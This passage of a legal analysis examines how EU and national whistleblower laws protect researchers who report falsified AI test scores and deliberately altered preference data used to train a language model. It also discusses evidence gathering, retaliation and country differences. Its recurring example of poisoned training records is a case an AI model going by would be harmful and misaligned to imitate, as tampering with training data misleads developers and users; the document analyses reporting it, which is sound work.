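Protection for people who report infringements thus began well before many of the duties whose breach they might want to report. The AI Act will not require recruitment tools to be appropriately accurate until December 2027. If a researcher discovers in December 2026 that colleagues have falsified such a tool's accuracy tests, it is doubtful whether the Directive protects a report made at that time.

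The Directive supports the researcher by covering potential breaches that are very likely to occur, and a warning is most useful before release. However, conduct that is lawful today does not become a breach because a later rule would forbid it, and "potential" more naturally describes an act that has not yet happened than a law that has not yet taken effect.

Whether the alteration is a reportable breach probably depends on the planned release date. If the employer intends to launch the tool in January 2028 with the false results in its documentation, a breach is very likely and the researcher has a good case. If the launch is in early 2027, a breach may never occur, because under the transitional rule in Article 111, as amended, the high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market when those duties take effect only if their design later changes significantly. Providers of systems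 meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. With an early 2027 launch, the researcher would do better to rely on a law that already applies.

### Routes that do not depend on the AI Act

Several such laws are within the Directive's scope, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act expressly leaves other Union law in place during development. When White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) appeared, changes to data protection and network security rules were still under negotiation, so the existing rules remained in force.

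The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when records concern identifiable people. A preference record linked to a particular annotator contains information about that person's choice. Reversing the choice makes the information false, which arguably breaks the GDPR's accuracy requirement. Members of the public may also have typed private details into the questions. If the 250 altered records contain no information about identifiable people, the GDPR does not apply.

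Network security law is a poorer fit. The main EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires certain organisations to manage security risks and report serious incidents. It covers research organisations that aim to exploit their results commercially, but does not automatically cover universities or basic-science institutes. Even where it applies, an intruder who altered data on the institute's servers would be a clearer case than a supplier who delivered the same doctored data through the normal channel, because the supplier has not broken into anything.

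Procurement law governs how a public institute chooses its suppliers. It could cover an annotation firm that lied in its bid, or a group leader who steered the contract towards a friend. Bad work under a properly awarded contract is usually a contractual matter. Product safety law applies to AI inside a product such as a medical device or a toy, and is hardly relevant to a language model that recommends the wrong printer.

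Consumer law comes closer to covering the effect of the altered records. EU rules on unfair commercial practices forbid traders, and anyone acting on their behalf, to disguise advertising. If the favoured company paid for the alteration, the model's recommendations would be hidden advertising. Anyone reporting this would need grounds to suspect a payment, since a biased recommendation alone does not show one.

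The EU's financial interests form a separate category in Article 2 of the Directive. EU law on fraud against the Union's budget covers false or incomplete statements on any subject, including AI, that lead to the wrongful payment or retention of EU money.

### Four versions of the institute example

The legal position of the researcher who found the altered records and the inflated score (80% instead of 76%) depends on what the institute does with the model.

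If the model never leaves the laboratory, the AI Act most likely does not apply, because the institute built it for research, uses it only in experiments and has not released it. The group leader may have committed serious research misconduct, and the institute may have a claim against the firm, but neither is a listed breach. Unless the case involves personal data, a procurement offence or EU funding, the researcher would have to rely on national law for protection. The position could change if the institute has fixed a release date, because a later breach might then be very likely. It could also change if the purchasing office starts using the model for advice on which equipment to buy. On Pistillo's reading, the institute would then have put a system into service for a non-scientific purpose, though there would be nothing to report unless it also breached a particular duty.

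On Wernick and Meding's argument, the Act may apply if the institute publishes the weights, and a model of this kind would probably count as general-purpose. Article 53 requires providers of such models to document their testing and its results, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A documented score of 80% would misstate the results. However, providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. A summary that correctly names the annotation firm's data would probably satisfy the Act even if 250 of the records were false, so quite possibly neither change infringes it.

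Wernick and Meding advise researchers to license downloads for research use only, which strengthens the claim that a release is purely scientific. But a licence with that restriction is not free and open-source in the Act's sense, so if the research argument fails, the institute must document its results and the false score becomes reportable. The altered records are a harder case because the Act's ban on some manipulative and deceptive AI applies only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely, and buying a slightly worse product would rarely count. Consumer law is more promising if there are signs that the company paid.

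When a hospital tries the model on patients' data, the legal position depends on how it does so. Running the model on stored records in a laboratory is probably still development under Article 2(8), although the GDPR's strict rules on health data apply. The amendment's new Article 4a allows some use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but it doesn't generally permit testing models on patients' files. If the hospital relied on patients' consent and told them that the model scored 80%, the consent may not have been properly informed, which gives the researcher a listed law to cite, the GDPR.

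If doctors act on the model's answers, the development exemption no longer covers the trial. Software meant for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, and the rules on testing devices on patients already apply. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission's draft guidelines confirm that emergency triage tools which qualify as medical devices must meet both the medical device rules and the AI Act. The AI Act's high-risk duties for devices do not start until August 2028. Its conditions for real-world testing kept the earlier date, and the 2026 amendment extended them to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. But these conditions depend on a high-risk classification whose own rules have not started, so it is uncertain how much they require today. The researcher has a stronger basis in medical device law, particularly if an ethics committee approved the trial after seeing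 the false score, or if the favoured company sells treatments that the model recommends.

The clearest breach arises when the false score goes into an EU grant report. Suppose the grant agreement requires a score of at least 78% for the final payment. The model scored 76%, so by reporting 80% the institute would obtain money to which it was not entitled. The research exemptions and postponed dates are irrelevant because the rule concerns the EU's money rather than its AI policy. The case is weaker if the report mentions the score only in passing and no payment depends on it. This route is not available if the grant is purely national.

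The firm that wrote the script may have deceived the institute, but the group leader knew the truth. Submitting the figure anyway would make the institute's own report false. Telling the researcher to stay quiet would then be an attempt to conceal a breach, and the researcher could report that attempt too.

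## Who is protected, on what conditions and against what

A false score in an EU grant report can be a reportable breach. The Whistleblower Directive protects people who report one only if they learned of it through work, had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true, and used a route that the Directive recognises. They can then challenge retaliation in court and have a defence if their employer sues over confidential information. These are minimum rules that each member state has to write into its own law, and some have done so badly.

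### Who the Directive covers

Article 4 covers people who learned of a breach in a work-related context, in the private or public sector. They include workers, civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, paid or unpaid trainees, and people who work under the direction of contractors and suppliers. Former staff qualify, as do job applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment. The list is a minimum, so others may qualify too.

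In the recitals, the European Union justifies special protection on the grounds that people depend economically on those they work for. Volunteers may not need the organisation's money, but it can still hurt their careers with a bad reference. Under recital 37, protection does not depend on nationality, and member states should consider all the circumstances rather than only the formal relationship.

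A doctoral student with an employment contract is clearly a worker. EU law defines a worker as someone who performs services for another person, under that person's direction, for a certain time and for pay. A student on a stipend may not fit this definition, especially if an outside foundation pays the stipend and expects only progress on a thesis. The student looks much more like a worker if the university pays and a professor assigns tasks on the group's model. Otherwise, the student could claim to be a trainee or argue that the directive's list of protected people is not exhaustive. It seems better to read the directive as covering such students, because a supervisor can damage a student's career as badly as an employer can. Coverage is less certain in some countries. The European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024) found that several national laws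 left out categories such as trainees and that a few treated the list as complete.

Visiting researchers usually have an employer elsewhere, but they can still report the host institute because they deal with it through work. Recital 87 extends the ban on retaliation to acts by managers and colleagues there, so the host could not lawfully end the visit because of a report. If a home university outside the EU punishes the visitor, a European court may be unable to do much about it.

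An annotator employed by a supplier can report both the supplier and the institute that buys the data. A freelance annotator, paid by the task, counts as self-employed. Freelancers may be easier to punish because the firm can stop sending them work, but early termination of a contract for services is a form of retaliation under the Directive.

Article 4 also protects people who could suffer for their connection with the whistleblower, such as a colleague who confidentially reruns a test to check the score or a spouse who works at the same institute. The protection extends to a company the whistleblower owns, which the institute might otherwise drop as a supplier.

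Only a human being (a "natural person") can be a reporting person under Article 5, so an AI agent that monitors training data and flags tampering does not qualify, and switching it off is not retaliation against a reporting person. An engineer who reads the agent's alert and reports it can qualify, and the alert may give the engineer the reasonable grounds needed. If a manager deletes the alert to hide a breach, the engineer can report the deletion too.

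### What the person must believe

Under Article 6, the person must have had reasonable grounds to believe, at the time of the report, that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. Recital 43 extends protection to people who have no positive evidence but raise reasonable concerns, though it excludes unsubstantiated rumours and information that is already fully public. A researcher who hears that an annotation firm "fixes" its data has only a rumour, but the suspicion becomes reasonable if the researcher then compares some of the delivered records with the annotators' original choices and finds several reversed.

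Whistleblowers who make an honest mistake are still protected. In the institute example, a researcher who reported suspected manipulation would keep that protection even if the 50 questions turned out to have been dropped through carelessness. It is still safer to report that the script drops 50 questions, all of which the model got wrong, than to report that the firm committed fraud.

Researchers who reasonably but wrongly believe that the conduct they report falls within the Directive's scope can still be protected, but not if their complaint is obviously only about the order of names on a paper. A researcher who is unsure could write a dated note of which rule the conduct seems to break, and why.

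A whistleblower's motive does not affect whether they qualify for protection. A postdoctoral researcher who dislikes the group leader, or hopes to get a rival's job, has the same protection as one who acts purely from conscience. *Raising the Floor*, a 2026 study of national laws by the Government Accountability Project, a US advocacy group, reports that early versions of the Directive required "good faith" and that legislators removed this requirement because it allowed employers to challenge the whistleblower's motives. The group accepts that motives can still affect whether a court believes the person's account.

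Article 6 also requires the person to report internally, report to a competent authority, or make a public disclosure, which must meet the stricter conditions of Article 15. People who report anonymously also qualify for protection if they are later identified and suffer retaliation.

### What counts as retaliation

Retaliation is any act or omission in a work-related context that is prompted by a report or public disclosure and causes, or may cause, unjustified harm to the person who made it. Article 19 forbids retaliation, including threats and attempts, and lists fifteen groups of examples, from dismissal to psychiatric referral.

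For researchers, the most important example may be the failure to renew a temporary contract. Many of them work on such contracts, so an institute can get rid of a critic by letting their contract expire. Article 19 of the Directive lists non-renewal as a possible form of retaliation. It also lists the failure to turn a temporary contract into a permanent one, but only if the worker had legitimate expectations of a permanent job. This condition does not apply to non-renewal.

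The Directive's list of prohibited retaliation also includes negative references and blacklisting, which it describes as a formal or informal agreement across a sector that may keep someone from finding work. In a small research field, one phone call from a professor to the head of another laboratory could have the same effect without any agreement. A single call might not be blacklisting in this sense, but it could still count as a negative reference or as harm to the person's reputation.

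Article 19 does not list some punishments specific to research, such as removing someone's name from a paper, cutting off their access to computing power or delaying approval of their thesis. They should still count as retaliation if a report prompted them, because the list only gives examples and the general definition is broad. Ostracism is on the list, so a group that stops inviting the whistleblower to its meetings may also be retaliating. Under recital 87, the ban covers acts by colleagues that the employer encourages or tolerates.

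An employer may still make decisions unrelated to the whistleblower's report. If a grant runs out and every contract it paid for ends on the same day, the whistleblower has no special right to stay employed.

### How the burden of proof moves

People who retaliate rarely admit it, and the employer usually controls the records that would show why it acted. Article 21(5) therefore shifts the burden of proof to the employer. If a researcher reports a false score in March and the institute declines to renew their contract in June, the researcher has to show in court only that they made the report, for example with a dated acknowledgement, and that losing the renewal was a detriment. The court must then presume that the institute acted in retaliation, unless the institute proves that it had "duly justified grounds".

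It is less clear what the institute has to prove. Suppose it can afford to renew the contracts of only two of its three postdoctoral researchers, and the whistleblower has published the least. That could be a justified ground for not renewing the whistleblower's contract. But if an email shows that the committee was undecided until somebody mentioned the report, the report also influenced the decision. An employer might argue that one good reason is enough under Article 21(5). Recital 93 is stricter and requires the employer to show that its action was "not linked in any way" to the report.

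Recitals do not bind courts. In Gerdemann's *Europe's New Whistleblowing Laws* (2023), Ninon Colneric explains that the EU's Court of Justice does not let a recital override an article or give it a meaning clearly contrary to its wording. But the Court also considers a rule's context and purpose, and tries to avoid readings that would make the rule ineffective. Recital 93 is compatible with the article, since a decision that the report influenced is hard to call "duly" justified. The European Commission also says the employer must prove that there was no link. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Implementing the EU Directive on Whistleblowing* likewise would require the employer to show that its reasons were entirely independent of the report and that the report had no effect.

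The strict reading has a practical advantage. The Government Accountability Project warns that if any justified reason is enough, an employer has an incentive to investigate the whistleblower after the report until it finds one. Most people have broken some minor rule at work, so a determined employer will often find something.

The presumption applies in proceedings about the harm the person suffered, such as a labour court claim, but does not change the rules of a criminal trial. An employer can still defeat the presumption, perhaps with minutes showing that a committee refused the renewal before anyone made a report.

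A whistleblower who wins is entitled to full compensation under national law. According to recital 94, this could include reinstatement, lost wages, future losses and compensation for distress. Because cases can last for years, Article 21(6) also provides for interim relief, which might keep someone in their job until the court decides. Article 20 requires member states to offer free, independent advice and, in some proceedings, legal aid. But *How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026) found that access to independent advice was limited and that charities often filled the gap without adequate funding.

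### Confidentiality clauses and trade secrets

Most researchers have signed an agreement to keep their employer's information confidential. Institutes also sign non-disclosure agreements with suppliers, and an annotation firm might regard its preference records as a trade secret. Under Article 21(2), a person who reports in accordance with the Directive does not violate such restrictions if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Article 21(7) provides a defence against lawsuits for defamation, copyright infringement, breach of data protection rules or disclosure of trade secrets.

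Under recital 91, this immunity does not cover superfluous information that the person had no reasonable grounds to think necessary. To show that someone altered the preference data in the institute example, the researcher would need the 250 altered records, whatever shows their original form, and perhaps some unaltered records for comparison. Handing over all 1,000,000 records would be harder to justify, and attaching the firm's price list would be harder still. If the firm sues, recital 97 puts the burden on it to prove that the researcher did not meet the Directive's conditions.

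Article 24 requires member states to ensure that no agreement, workplace policy or condition of employment can waive or limit the Directive's rights. Otherwise, employers could put a waiver into every standard contract, and a new doctoral student would be in no position to refuse it. The non-disclosure agreement still covers disclosures the Directive does not protect, so a researcher who reports the altered records to an authority may not give the firm's methods to a competitor.

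### Gathering the evidence

The immunity for obtaining a document is narrower than the immunity for disclosing it. Under Article 21(3), a person is not liable for acquiring or accessing the information unless doing so was a "self-standing criminal offence", in which case national criminal law applies.

Recital 92 supports immunity, for example, for people who copy documents that they may lawfully see, or take them off the premises, even if their contract forbids it. It also supports immunity for people who read a co-worker's emails or open files that they do not normally use, if this raises only a question of civil, administrative or employment law. Its examples of criminal offences are hacking and physical trespass.

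The European Commission interprets the limit more generously, taking a "self-standing" offence to be one that is unrelated to the report or not necessary for revealing a breach. A researcher who broke into an account because there was no other way to expose a breach might therefore escape punishment. This reading is hard to reconcile with recital 92, which leaves hacking to national criminal law, although it also says that national courts should consider whether the act was necessary and proportionate. Colneric's account of the Court's methods gives the Commission some support, because the Court interprets exceptions strictly and the criminal limit is an exception to the immunity. But a researcher would be unwise to rely on the Commission's reading, because only the Court can settle the question and the Commission found that roughly half of the member states had transposed this rule incorrectly,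 mostly by omitting the idea of "self-standing".

#### Reading logs

A researcher who is allowed to open the training logs can read them and copy the relevant entries. This is the safest of the likely ways to collect evidence, even if a confidentiality clause applies. Copying from logs that the researcher can open but doesn't normally need should also be fine, because recital 92 includes files outside a person's normal work. It is still sensible to copy only what bears on the suspected breach, particularly if the logs contain personal information about colleagues.

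#### Copying model weights

Copying the weights is riskier, even for a researcher with permission to use them. If the institute has already published the model, the weights are not secret. But the weights of an unreleased model may be the institute's most valuable asset. Copying them to a private computer could be a crime in some countries, for example under trade secret laws, and the researcher would have to explain why it was necessary.

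Often nobody would need the model's weights, because the altered records and the edit history can show that someone changed the data. The weights matter more if the question is whether the change affected the model's answers, or if somebody may be about to delete the evidence. Even then, the researcher could record the cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short code calculated from its contents that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. An authority could later use the hash to check that it had received the right version. If the researcher does give an authority the weights, Article 16(4) forbids the authority to use or disclose trade secrets beyond what proper follow-up requires.

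#### Using a colleague's password

Logging in with a colleague's password is the most dangerous of the three. Recital 92 tolerates reading a co-worker's emails when this raises only a workplace issue, which might be the case if the messages were in a shared folder. But using someone else's password to get past a security barrier may well be the crime of unauthorised access. The colleague's consent may not help, because the institute decides who can enter its systems. The researcher could instead report the suspicion and say where the evidence probably is, since an investigator may have the power to demand it.

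A crime committed while gathering evidence does not cancel the protection for the report. Recital 92 preserves the defences in Article 21(7), so the researcher might face prosecution for the login and still have a defence to a lawsuit over the disclosure. But the employer could argue that it dismissed the researcher for the login, not the report. Courts might well accept that as a justified ground if the employer also dismisses other people who share passwords.

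Human rights law may provide a further defence. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of Raphaël Halet, who gave a journalist confidential tax documents from his employer, the accounting firm PwC. The Court held that the public interest in the disclosure outweighed all its harmful effects, including the theft of data, and that his criminal conviction was disproportionate. The Court weighed the facts of one case, in which the documents had made an essential contribution to a debate of European importance, so the decision does not give researchers a general right to take data. The judgment came more than six years after Halet was first convicted.

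The Government Accountability Project counted about five countries whose laws protect whistleblowers only once they report, leaving them exposed while they are still collecting evidence.

### Identities, the accused and false reports

Under Article 16, only staff authorised to handle a report may learn the reporting person's identity, unless that person explicitly agrees. The same rule covers any information that could reveal that identity. Confidentiality is hard to maintain in a small research group. If only two people can open the preference records, a question about "irregularities in the preference data" may reveal who reported them. National law may require disclosure of the person's identity for an official investigation or court case, but the person must normally receive written notice of the reasons first.

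Article 22 guarantees the accused person the presumption of innocence, a fair trial, the right to be heard and access to the file. Authorities must also protect the accused person's identity while the investigation continues. An organisation can be the accused, so these rights also apply to the annotation firm. They are important in disputes like the one at ByteDance, where the accused intern blamed another intern.

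The whistleblower's right to confidentiality can conflict with the rights of the person accused. An accused group leader may need the whole file to answer the accusation, but may be able to tell from it who made the report. The group leader might also use data protection law to request all the personal information that the institute holds about them, including its source. Under Recital 84 of the Whistleblower Directive, member states should restrict such requests where necessary to prevent attempts to identify the whistleblower. An investigator can often reduce the conflict by finding independent evidence, such as a script and its edit history, which the group leader can respond to without knowing who pointed it out.

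People who knowingly report false information lose protection, and Article 23 requires member states to penalise them and provide for compensation. A researcher who invents altered records to damage a rival would face these penalties. Carelessness alone does not lead to them, but a very careless reporter may lack the reasonable grounds that protection requires. The same article requires penalties for people who obstruct a report, retaliate, bring vexatious lawsuits or reveal a whistleblower's identity.

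Reporting does not excuse the whistleblower's own part in the wrongdoing. If the researcher had helped to alter the records before reporting, national law would still govern that conduct under Article 21(4).

### National security and other exclusions

Article 3 preserves member states' responsibility for national security and leaves the rules on classified information in place. It also excludes reports about defence or security procurement unless EU law covers the contract. Important parts of the Directive might therefore not apply to an institute that tests a model for an army, even if the manipulation is the same as in a civilian project.

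Classification is a formal status under national or EU rules. An institute cannot create it by writing "confidential" on a scoring script, and funding from a defence ministry does not make every document in a project classified. But the European Commission found problems with these exclusions in about half of the member states. Some exclude all information related to national security, even when it concerns a subject that the Directive covers. A researcher on a defence project should get legal advice before showing the material to anyone, preferably from a lawyer cleared to see it.

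Article 3 of the EU Whistleblower Directive also preserves medical and legal privilege. If a hospital tests a model whose makers have falsified its score, a researcher may be able to report the false score but should not attach patients' records or letters between the institute and its lawyers.

### The postdoctoral researcher's position

The postdoctoral researcher in the institute example is a worker, even on a fixed-term contract. The researcher has strong factual grounds, having found the altered records and being able to recalculate the score. Whether the researcher could reasonably believe that the Directive covers the matter depends on how the institute uses the model. That belief is easiest to justify if the institute uses the false score to support a claim for EU grant money.

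The conversation with the group leader may not be enough to protect the researcher. The Directive defines internal reporting as oral or written communication within an organisation, which would include the conversation. But Article 6 requires an internal report to follow Article 7, which refers to official channels. The Government Accountability Project thinks that no formal channel is necessary, yet it found that most national laws protect reports made in the course of someone's duties only if they go through prescribed channels. The researcher should therefore make a dated, formal report as soon as possible rather than rely on the conversation, ideally before the institute decides whether to renew the contract.

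If the group leader hinted that speaking up would endanger the researcher's contract, that could already be an unlawful threat. If the institute later refuses to renew the contract, the researcher can show the formal report and the lost renewal, and the institute must then prove that it had other reasons. The contract's confidentiality clause would not be a defence for the institute.

The researcher can keep copies of the altered records, the evidence of their original form, the script and the 50 dropped answers, if they ordinarily have permission to open this material. The firm's internal messages might show whether anyone acted deliberately, but the researcher should leave those to investigators. The report should not name a culprit at the firm, because nothing the researcher has found shows who made either change.

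## How protection differs between European countries

A researcher who finds a hidden alteration that breaks none of the rules listed in the Whistleblower Directive has to rely on national law for protection. The institute example is hardest when the model never leaves the laboratory, its funding is entirely national, and the preference records identify nobody. In that case, Norway and Ireland would probably still protect a report about the altered records and the false score. Germany would protect it only if the facts suggested a crime, and in Switzerland protection would depend on who employs the researcher.

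### Countries that stay close to the Directive

All 27 EU countries now have a whistleblower law. The Commission's 2024 review found that a large majority had gone beyond the Directive's requirements by extending its protection to other areas of national law, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *European Commission Report on EU Whistleblowing Directive*. But the Government Accountability Project lists seven countries that limit protection to breaches of EU law or set a higher threshold for breaches of domestic law: Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Spain and, in the private sector only, Belgium. A Belgian researcher at a public institute may therefore have protection that one in a company laboratory lacks, even if both find the same altered records.

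NEIWA (2026), a network of the national authorities that deal with whistleblowers, told the Commission that people are often unsure whether the Directive covers their concern, which delays or discourages reports. It added that countries have widened the scope in different ways, which complicates cross-border cases. If the institute were in France and the annotation firm in Estonia, a researcher and an annotator could report the same 250 records under laws that differ greatly in what they cover.

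### Germany

Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023, the *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen*, protects people who report any criminal offence. It also covers breaches punishable only by an administrative fine, if the rule protects life, health or the rights of employees, and breaches of a long list of other federal, state and EU rules. Research misconduct is not a separate category, so a researcher's protection depends mainly on whether the reported conduct is a criminal offence.

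An inflated score can be part of a fraud if the institute uses it to obtain money, though inflating a score is not a crime in itself. The Act covers such fraud even when the funder is German, so it is wider than the Directive's category for fraud against the EU budget.

The altered records are harder to classify. German law makes it an offence to unlawfully alter data that someone else has the right to control. An employee in Germany who sabotaged a colleague's training run, as ByteDance alleges its intern did, could well commit that offence. An annotation firm that changed its own records before delivering them probably would not, although charging the institute for records it knew to be false might be fraud. If the 80% appears only in a laboratory notebook and nobody paid anything because of it, there may be no crime to report and no protection under the Act.

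Protection also depends on how a person reports. Section 1 protects people who report to the offices the Act provides for or who make a disclosure, so the conversation with the group leader would probably not be protected.

Germany has added breaches of the AI Act to its whistleblower law's list, closing the gap that can arise when a national list omits a new EU law. The implementing law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), made this change from 29 July 2026, four days before Article 87 of the AI Act took effect. Without the entry, a researcher might have had to argue that the duty breached protects health or employees. The entry presumably covers the AI Act as amended, because it names no version, whereas the implementing law's provisions on fines refer to the text of 13 June 2024. A report about a public institute still qualifies,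 although German authorities cannot fine public bodies for AI Act breaches. The entry does not help in the laboratory-only case, which the research exemption probably covers.

Critics think the German law falls short of the Directive in other ways. In September 2023 the German association Whistleblower-Netzwerk sent the Commission a dozen complaints (*12 Beschwerden gegen die Bundesrepublik Deutschland wegen Verstößen gegen die Hinweisgeberschutz-Richtlinie*, 2023). Ninon Colneric, a former judge at the EU's Court of Justice, sits on the association's advisory board.

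### France, the Netherlands and Ireland

French law relies much less on lists. Under the Sapin II law, as amended in 2022, a whistleblower may report a crime, any breach of EU or French law, or a threat or harm to the general interest. The amendment removed the 2016 requirement that the threat be serious. France does not need to list the AI Act separately, because Sapin II already covers breaches of any EU law.

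A biased model that nobody outside the laboratory uses may not threaten the general interest. But the French Research Code requires research to respect scientific integrity, so that it is honest and rigorous. Deliberately inflating a score arguably breaks that rule even if the score is never shared outside the laboratory.

France also has stronger practical protections than the Directive requires. Courts can order payment of a whistleblower's legal fees and living expenses, as the Government Accountability Project notes, and the Criminal Code protects whistleblowers who take documents whose contents they learned lawfully. But French law protects only whistleblowers who act in good faith and receive no direct payment for the report. A postdoctoral researcher who has long quarrelled with the group leader might therefore have to defend their motives, which the Directive was meant to prevent.

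The Dutch Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 covers breaches of EU law and also social abuses (*maatschappelijke misstanden*). A social abuse is conduct that affects the public interest and either breaks a rule or is improper and endangers public health, safety, the environment, or the proper functioning of a public service or a business. The rule can be statutory or an internal one that the law required the employer to make. Conduct affects the public interest if the matter goes beyond personal interests and is either serious or part of a pattern.

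A public institute that knowingly works with falsified results is arguably not functioning properly. The researcher would have to show that this is serious. The group leader's order to stay quiet supports the researcher's case, because it suggests that the institute would not have corrected the score. A single false figure in an internal presentation would be a much weaker case.

Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014, amended in 2022, covers several kinds of wrongdoing that fit the example, including failure to comply with any legal obligation other than those in the worker's own contract. The annotation firm had a contract to supply genuine preference records and a working script, so secretly falsifying either would probably qualify. The Act also covers improper use of public money, gross mismanagement by a public body, and attempts to hide any of these. A researcher could therefore report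 the false score without having to identify a rule about AI. The reporter's motive is irrelevant under the Act.

Under Irish law, a worker who reports to an outside authority must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, a stricter test than the Act sets for internal reports. The Government Accountability Project counts Ireland among nine countries that restrict the free choice between internal and external reporting. This hardly matters for the altered script, since the researcher can recalculate the score. A suspicion that the favoured company paid for the alteration would be harder to report externally.

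### The United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland

The Directive does not bind these three countries. The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 resembles the Irish law, which borrowed much from it. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest and that it tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to health or safety, or another wrong listed in the Act. British tribunals have long accepted contractual duties as legal obligations, so breaches of the firm's contract or of a funder's conditions could qualify.

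The UK Act's main weakness is its limited coverage. It protects employees and other workers, including many agency staff, but generally not volunteers or people who are truly in business on their own account. A doctoral student on a stipend could easily fall outside it. The Act also sets easier conditions for reports to the employer or to a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body the government has listed for a particular subject. The Information Commissioner, for example, takes reports about data protection. If no listed body deals with a false test score, a worker who reports it outside the institute has to meet stricter conditions.

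Of the European laws compared here, Norway's Working Environment Act most clearly covers reports of fabricated results. Employees may report conditions that break the law, the employer's written ethical guidelines, or ethical norms with broad support in society. Fabricating results at a typical Norwegian institute violates all three, because Norway has a research ethics act. A researcher who reported fabrication would not need to show that anyone outside the laboratory was at risk. If they were treated badly afterwards and could give reason to believe that this was retaliation, the employer would have to show that it was not.

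Switzerland has no general whistleblower statute for private-sector employees, and in 2020 its parliament rejected a bill that would have set rules for them. Courts instead weigh the employee's duty of loyalty against the public interest. They expect employees to report to the employer first, then to an authority, and to go public only as a last resort. If a dismissal was abusive, a court can award up to six months' pay but normally cannot reinstate the employee.

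Swiss federal employees are better protected. They must report serious crimes, may report other irregularities to the Federal Audit Office, and can get their jobs back if their employer dismisses them for reporting in good faith. These rules also cover staff at ETH Zurich and EPFL, the universities that developed Apertus. A researcher who left EPFL for a start-up would lose most of this protection.

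The table compares the seven systems. The scores, which exist only for EU members, measure the whole law and not just its breadth.

| Country | What the law covers beyond the Directive's list | Would it cover the laboratory-only case? | Government Accountability Project score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | All crimes and some breaches that lead to fines | Only if the facts suggest a crime | 10 |
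| France | Any breach of law; threats to the general interest | Probably | 16 |
| Netherlands | Social abuses | Possibly, if serious or part of a pattern | 12 |
| Ireland | Breaches of most legal obligations; misuse of public money | Probably | 16.5 |
| United Kingdom | Breaches of legal obligations, if the report is in the public interest | Probably, for a worker | – |
| Norway | Breaches of law, written ethical guidelines or shared ethical norms | Almost certainly | – |
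| Switzerland | Irregularities, for federal staff only | Probably for federal staff, doubtful for others | – |

### The European Court of Human Rights

All seven countries have signed the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 10 protects freedom of expression. The Court in Strasbourg has used it to protect whistleblowers even where national law did not. Its case law is most useful for disclosures about conduct that breaks no listed rule, because it does not depend on a list.

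The Court set out its test in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, who ran the press department of the Prosecutor General's Office, gave a newspaper two letters suggesting that politicians and officials had interfered in a criminal case against police officers. His employer dismissed him. The Court considered six things: whether he had another effective way to report, how much the information mattered to the public, whether it was authentic, what damage the disclosure did, whether he acted in good faith, and how severe the penalty was. It found that Moldova had violated his rights.

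In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the Court applied the test to the case of Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse who had repeatedly told her managers that a state-owned nursing home in Berlin was short of staff. She then made a criminal complaint against the company, which dismissed her, and the German courts upheld the dismissal. Prosecutors had dropped the case, but the Court held that a person who reports in good faith cannot be expected to foresee whether an investigation will lead to charges. The ruling still matters within the EU because, according to NEIWA, some national laws do not protect people who go straight to the police or a prosecutor.

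In *Halet v. Luxembourg*, the 2023 case about leaked tax documents, the Court refined two of the criteria. It confirmed that the public interest can cover lawful but reprehensible conduct, and even matters that provoke serious public debate, although unlawful conduct carries the most weight. It also decided to count harm to anyone, such as clients, not just the employer.

If the postdoctoral researcher gives a journalist the altered records and the script, and the institute then refuses to renew their contract, the choice of channel would be the weakest point in the researcher's case. The researcher has told only the group leader, who was involved, and has not tried the director or an authority. The Court accepts direct disclosure when other routes would be useless or would probably lead to retaliation, but one bad conversation may not be enough to show this about an institute with 300 staff.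 A report to an authority would be much easier to defend.

The public interest depends on who relies on the model. If thousands of people have downloaded it, the hidden favouritism and the false score matter to them. If the model is used only in the laboratory, the researcher could still cite the public funding and the group leader's attempt to hide the problem, but these would carry less weight than actual harm to users.

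The authenticity criterion favours the researcher, who has the altered records and the script. The Court expects whistleblowers to check information as carefully as circumstances allow, but does not withdraw protection merely because some of it later proves wrong.

The disclosure would damage the institute's reputation and might expose the firm's trade secrets. The researcher can limit the harm by disclosing only what is necessary. Nothing in the example suggests bad faith, though a demand for payment or a threat to publish unless the contract continued would suggest it. Losing a job early in a research career is a severe penalty, and it may frighten colleagues into silence, which the Court also considers.

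On balance, the researcher would have a good claim if they had gone to an authority, but an uncertain one if they had gone straight to the press. The claim would be slow because a complainant must first use the national courts. Heinisch won in Strasbourg about six years after her dismissal. A Strasbourg judgment is against the state rather than the employer, so in practice it is often most useful as an argument in a national court.

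### Staff of EU bodies and international organisations

If an official at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's own research service, found that a colleague had altered a model, the EU's Staff Regulations would apply instead of a national whistleblower law. Article 22a covers illegal activity that harms the Union's interests and also conduct that may be a serious failure to meet an official's obligations. The second category could easily include falsifying a test, whether or not it breaks the AI Act. Officials have a duty to report, and those who stay silent risk disciplinary action.

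Officials may report to their superiors or directly to OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. Renouveau & Démocratie, a trade union for EU staff, argues in *The Draft Revision of the Whistleblowing Internal Rules Falls Drastically Short* that the Commission discourages direct reports to OLAF. The Commission's 2026 draft rules give examples of when staff might make one, such as when they suspect their superiors. The union says this makes a direct report look like an accusation. It also says that OLAF received no whistleblower referrals from Commission staff between 2021 and 2024, which the European Parliament has criticised too. The union was about to negotiate over the draft, so it had reason to put its case strongly. Still, good conduct alone is unlikely to explain four years without a referral from such a large organisation.

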